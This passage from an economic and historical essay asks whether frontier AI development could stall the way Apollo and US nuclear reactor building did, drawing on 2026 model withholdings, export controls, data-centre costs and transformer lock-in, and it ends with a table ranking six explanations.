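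OpenAI had already trained the model, which was better than its earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Withholding it looks like the kind of caution that could slow a whole industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had that month joined Amodei and others in calling for a slower pace, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But OpenAI expected its future models to be even more capable, and said it would work on their safety. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

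The US government had gone further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published on the law and national security website Lawfare, gives these dates. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis treats the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the president's June order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

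These were short pauses. The Anthropic models were unavailable for 19 days, while each Shuttle accident grounded the fleet for about two and a half years. The groundings also stopped the flights, whereas OpenAI and the Commerce Department only kept models from customers, and companies could continue training. For a pause to become a long gap, a government would have to ban training by every company able to do it and keep the ban after engineers had fixed whatever went wrong.

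The June order shows that a government can act against a frontier company within days and without a new law. That is more power over private AI than most people would have guessed, given Washington's preference for voluntary promises.

After a serious accident, a government's use of this power would depend on how much it valued the next model. Officials counted danger against Apollo only once they saw little value in another landing. Governments and companies now want the next AI model about as much as Kennedy's officials wanted the Moon, so they would most likely respond to an accident by fixing the problem and resuming after a delay, as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire.

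But astronauts volunteer for the danger, while an AI accident could kill people who never agreed to any risk. Voters might then demand a much stronger response than they did after *Challenger*. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because reactor accidents can also harm people who never accepted the risk, and because private companies in the United States built reactors under government licence and sold the electricity to customers.

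### Nuclear power as a closer comparison

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Official studies found that the radiation had killed nobody. American power companies then ordered no new reactors until 2008. The two they ordered that year for the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

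US utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident cannot explain how the halt began. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but only four in 1975 and two in 1978. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, while interest rates and building costs had risen. The utilities eventually cancelled every order they had placed between 1974 and 1978.

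The accident helped prolong the halt. Regulators tightened the rules, and companies had to alter half-built plants while interest on their debt mounted. Local trust also mattered. On Long Island, a power company spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor and finished it in the 1980s, but county and state officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the reactor never entered commercial service.

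Existing reactors kept running, and they still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. A long gap in AI would look much the same.

Other countries behaved differently after the same accident. France brought more than forty reactors into service after 1979 and came to get most of its electricity from them, and China is now building more reactors than any other country. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it shut the last three in April 2023. By the comparison test, an accident is not enough to stop nuclear building, and a country can stop without having had one. How a country responds to an accident depends on public trust, cost and the government's reasons for wanting reactors.

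The same could happen to AI in one country. After an accident, a government might require companies to prove each new model safe before training it. Each proof would take time, and the delay would be expensive. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A company that had borrowed the whole sum at 7.75 per cent, the rate one of Anthropic's data-centre projects pays on its debt, would owe about $2.9 billion in interest for each year of delay.

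However, a company waiting for permission to train a model can use its computers to serve customers, while a half-built reactor earns nothing. Delay would therefore ruin fewer AI companies than it did reactor projects. Delay would also make stopping easier for the companies, because they could keep earning money from their existing models, as power companies did from their existing reactors.

The strongest objection to the comparison is that power companies had a good substitute. A kilowatt-hour from coal is as useful as one from a reactor, so the United States could stop building reactors without falling far behind France. The substitute for a new AI model is an old one, and a country that settled for old models could fall behind in software, medicine and weapons. A company also loses out if it is delayed and its rivals are not. By Roodman and Bye's figure for newly reached levels of performance,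 the price drops by about two thirds in the first quarter. At that rate, a company that released its model six months after its rivals could charge only about a ninth of the original price.

So an accident could plausibly stop frontier training in one country for years, but a worldwide halt would need several governments to stop together. A very large accident might lead them to do that, since none could then be sure its own models were safe.

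### What could play the Shuttle's part

The Shuttle kept crews in low Earth orbit because it used up the money and could not go anywhere else. Lock-in could stop frontier AI in the same way only if companies were tied to something that absorbed their budgets and was no use for training better models.

Data centres are the obvious candidate for lock-in. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build but only about $0.9 billion a year to operate, so its owner has a strong reason to keep using it. Anthropic has committed to leasing more than a gigawatt of Google's chips for five years, and one of Anthropic's data-centre suppliers has leased a site for ten years. These payments are due whatever Anthropic decides about training.

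But a computer that runs a model can usually help to train one, whereas the Shuttle could not have reached the Moon. The companies that benefit from the commitments also want more computing. Broadcom, which supplies the Google-designed chips, has promised lenders up to $29 billion if Anthropic stops paying, and Google backs the rent on the buildings. Suppliers of the Space Launch System had similar interests, which helped to keep a Moon rocket program going.

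Particular chips are a weaker candidate for lock-in, because the leading companies buy from several makers. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and in 2026 it rented a data centre from its competitor xAI. The total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so buyers can evidently move away from Nvidia.

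Chipmakers could still steer the industry towards running models rather than training them. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its general AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This does not show that the new chips are bad at training, but if chipmakers went on to design mainly for running models, companies could end up with enormous data centres that were poorly suited to training new ones.

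Nearly all leading language models use variants of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and engineers have adapted their chips, software and skills to it. This closely resembles David's account of how the QWERTY keyboard became locked in. A better design might exist that nobody has the tools to train at full scale.

Competition among several companies doesn't fully prevent lock-in. QWERTY spread through a market with competing typewriter makers, and Arthur's model of lock-in has many independent buyers. Competition gives each company a reason to keep training models, but little reason to try a design that will work worse than current ones until the whole industry has spent years improving it.

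Lock-in to the transformer would stop frontier AI only if companies ran out of ways to improve it and also refused to pay for a switch. A company could test an alternative on a small scale for a tiny fraction of what it now spends. The first company to adopt a clearly better design would stand to gain a large reward, whereas NASA had no such reward for leaving the Shuttle.

A fourth possibility is that companies will cut training first when money or chips run short, because they owe their customers a reliable service. This is closer to what happened at NASA, where Congress found it easier to cut exploration than to strand a station with a crew on board. Competition discourages such cuts, since a company that neglected its next model would lose customers to one that had not. It would discourage them less if rising costs left only two companies at the frontier, and Epoch AI already sees signs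 that Anthropic and OpenAI are consolidating the market.

### The six explanations ranked

The table ranks the explanations by how far their conditions hold for AI in December 2026. No explanation meets all its conditions today, so even the top rank does not mean that a halt is likely. Risk aversion comes first because people have already held back frontier models out of caution. Public opinion comes just behind it because an accident could turn a widespread wish for rules into a law. Cost ranks above poor returns only because training is visibly becoming more expensive while customers are still paying. The two would work together, since rising costs alone would not rule out a model that earns more than it costs.

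| Rank | Explanation | How far its conditions hold for AI | What would change its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk aversion | Partly: OpenAI and the US government have held models back, but for weeks, and nobody stopped training | It would fall if a serious accident led only to repairs and a short delay |
| 2 | Public priorities | Partly: most Americans want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, but voters do not control the money | It would rise if Congress limited the size of training runs, and fall if safer models made the public less worried |
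| 3 | Cost | Partly: training costs are rising much faster than chips are improving, but companies can still pay and borrow | It would rise if the largest companies froze their training budgets and chips stopped getting cheaper |
| 4 | No economic return | Mostly not: customers pay for AI, though the builders of data centres need far more revenue | It would rise to the top if customers stopped paying extra for the newest models |
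| 5 | Lock-in | Mostly not: the commitments are huge, but companies can train new models on the same computers | It would rise if most new chips were unsuited to training, or if only one or two companies were left |
| 6 | Prestige satisfied | Hardly at all: companies pay for most of the work, and there is no agreed finish line | It would rise if governments became the main funders of training and named a goal that everyone could recognise |
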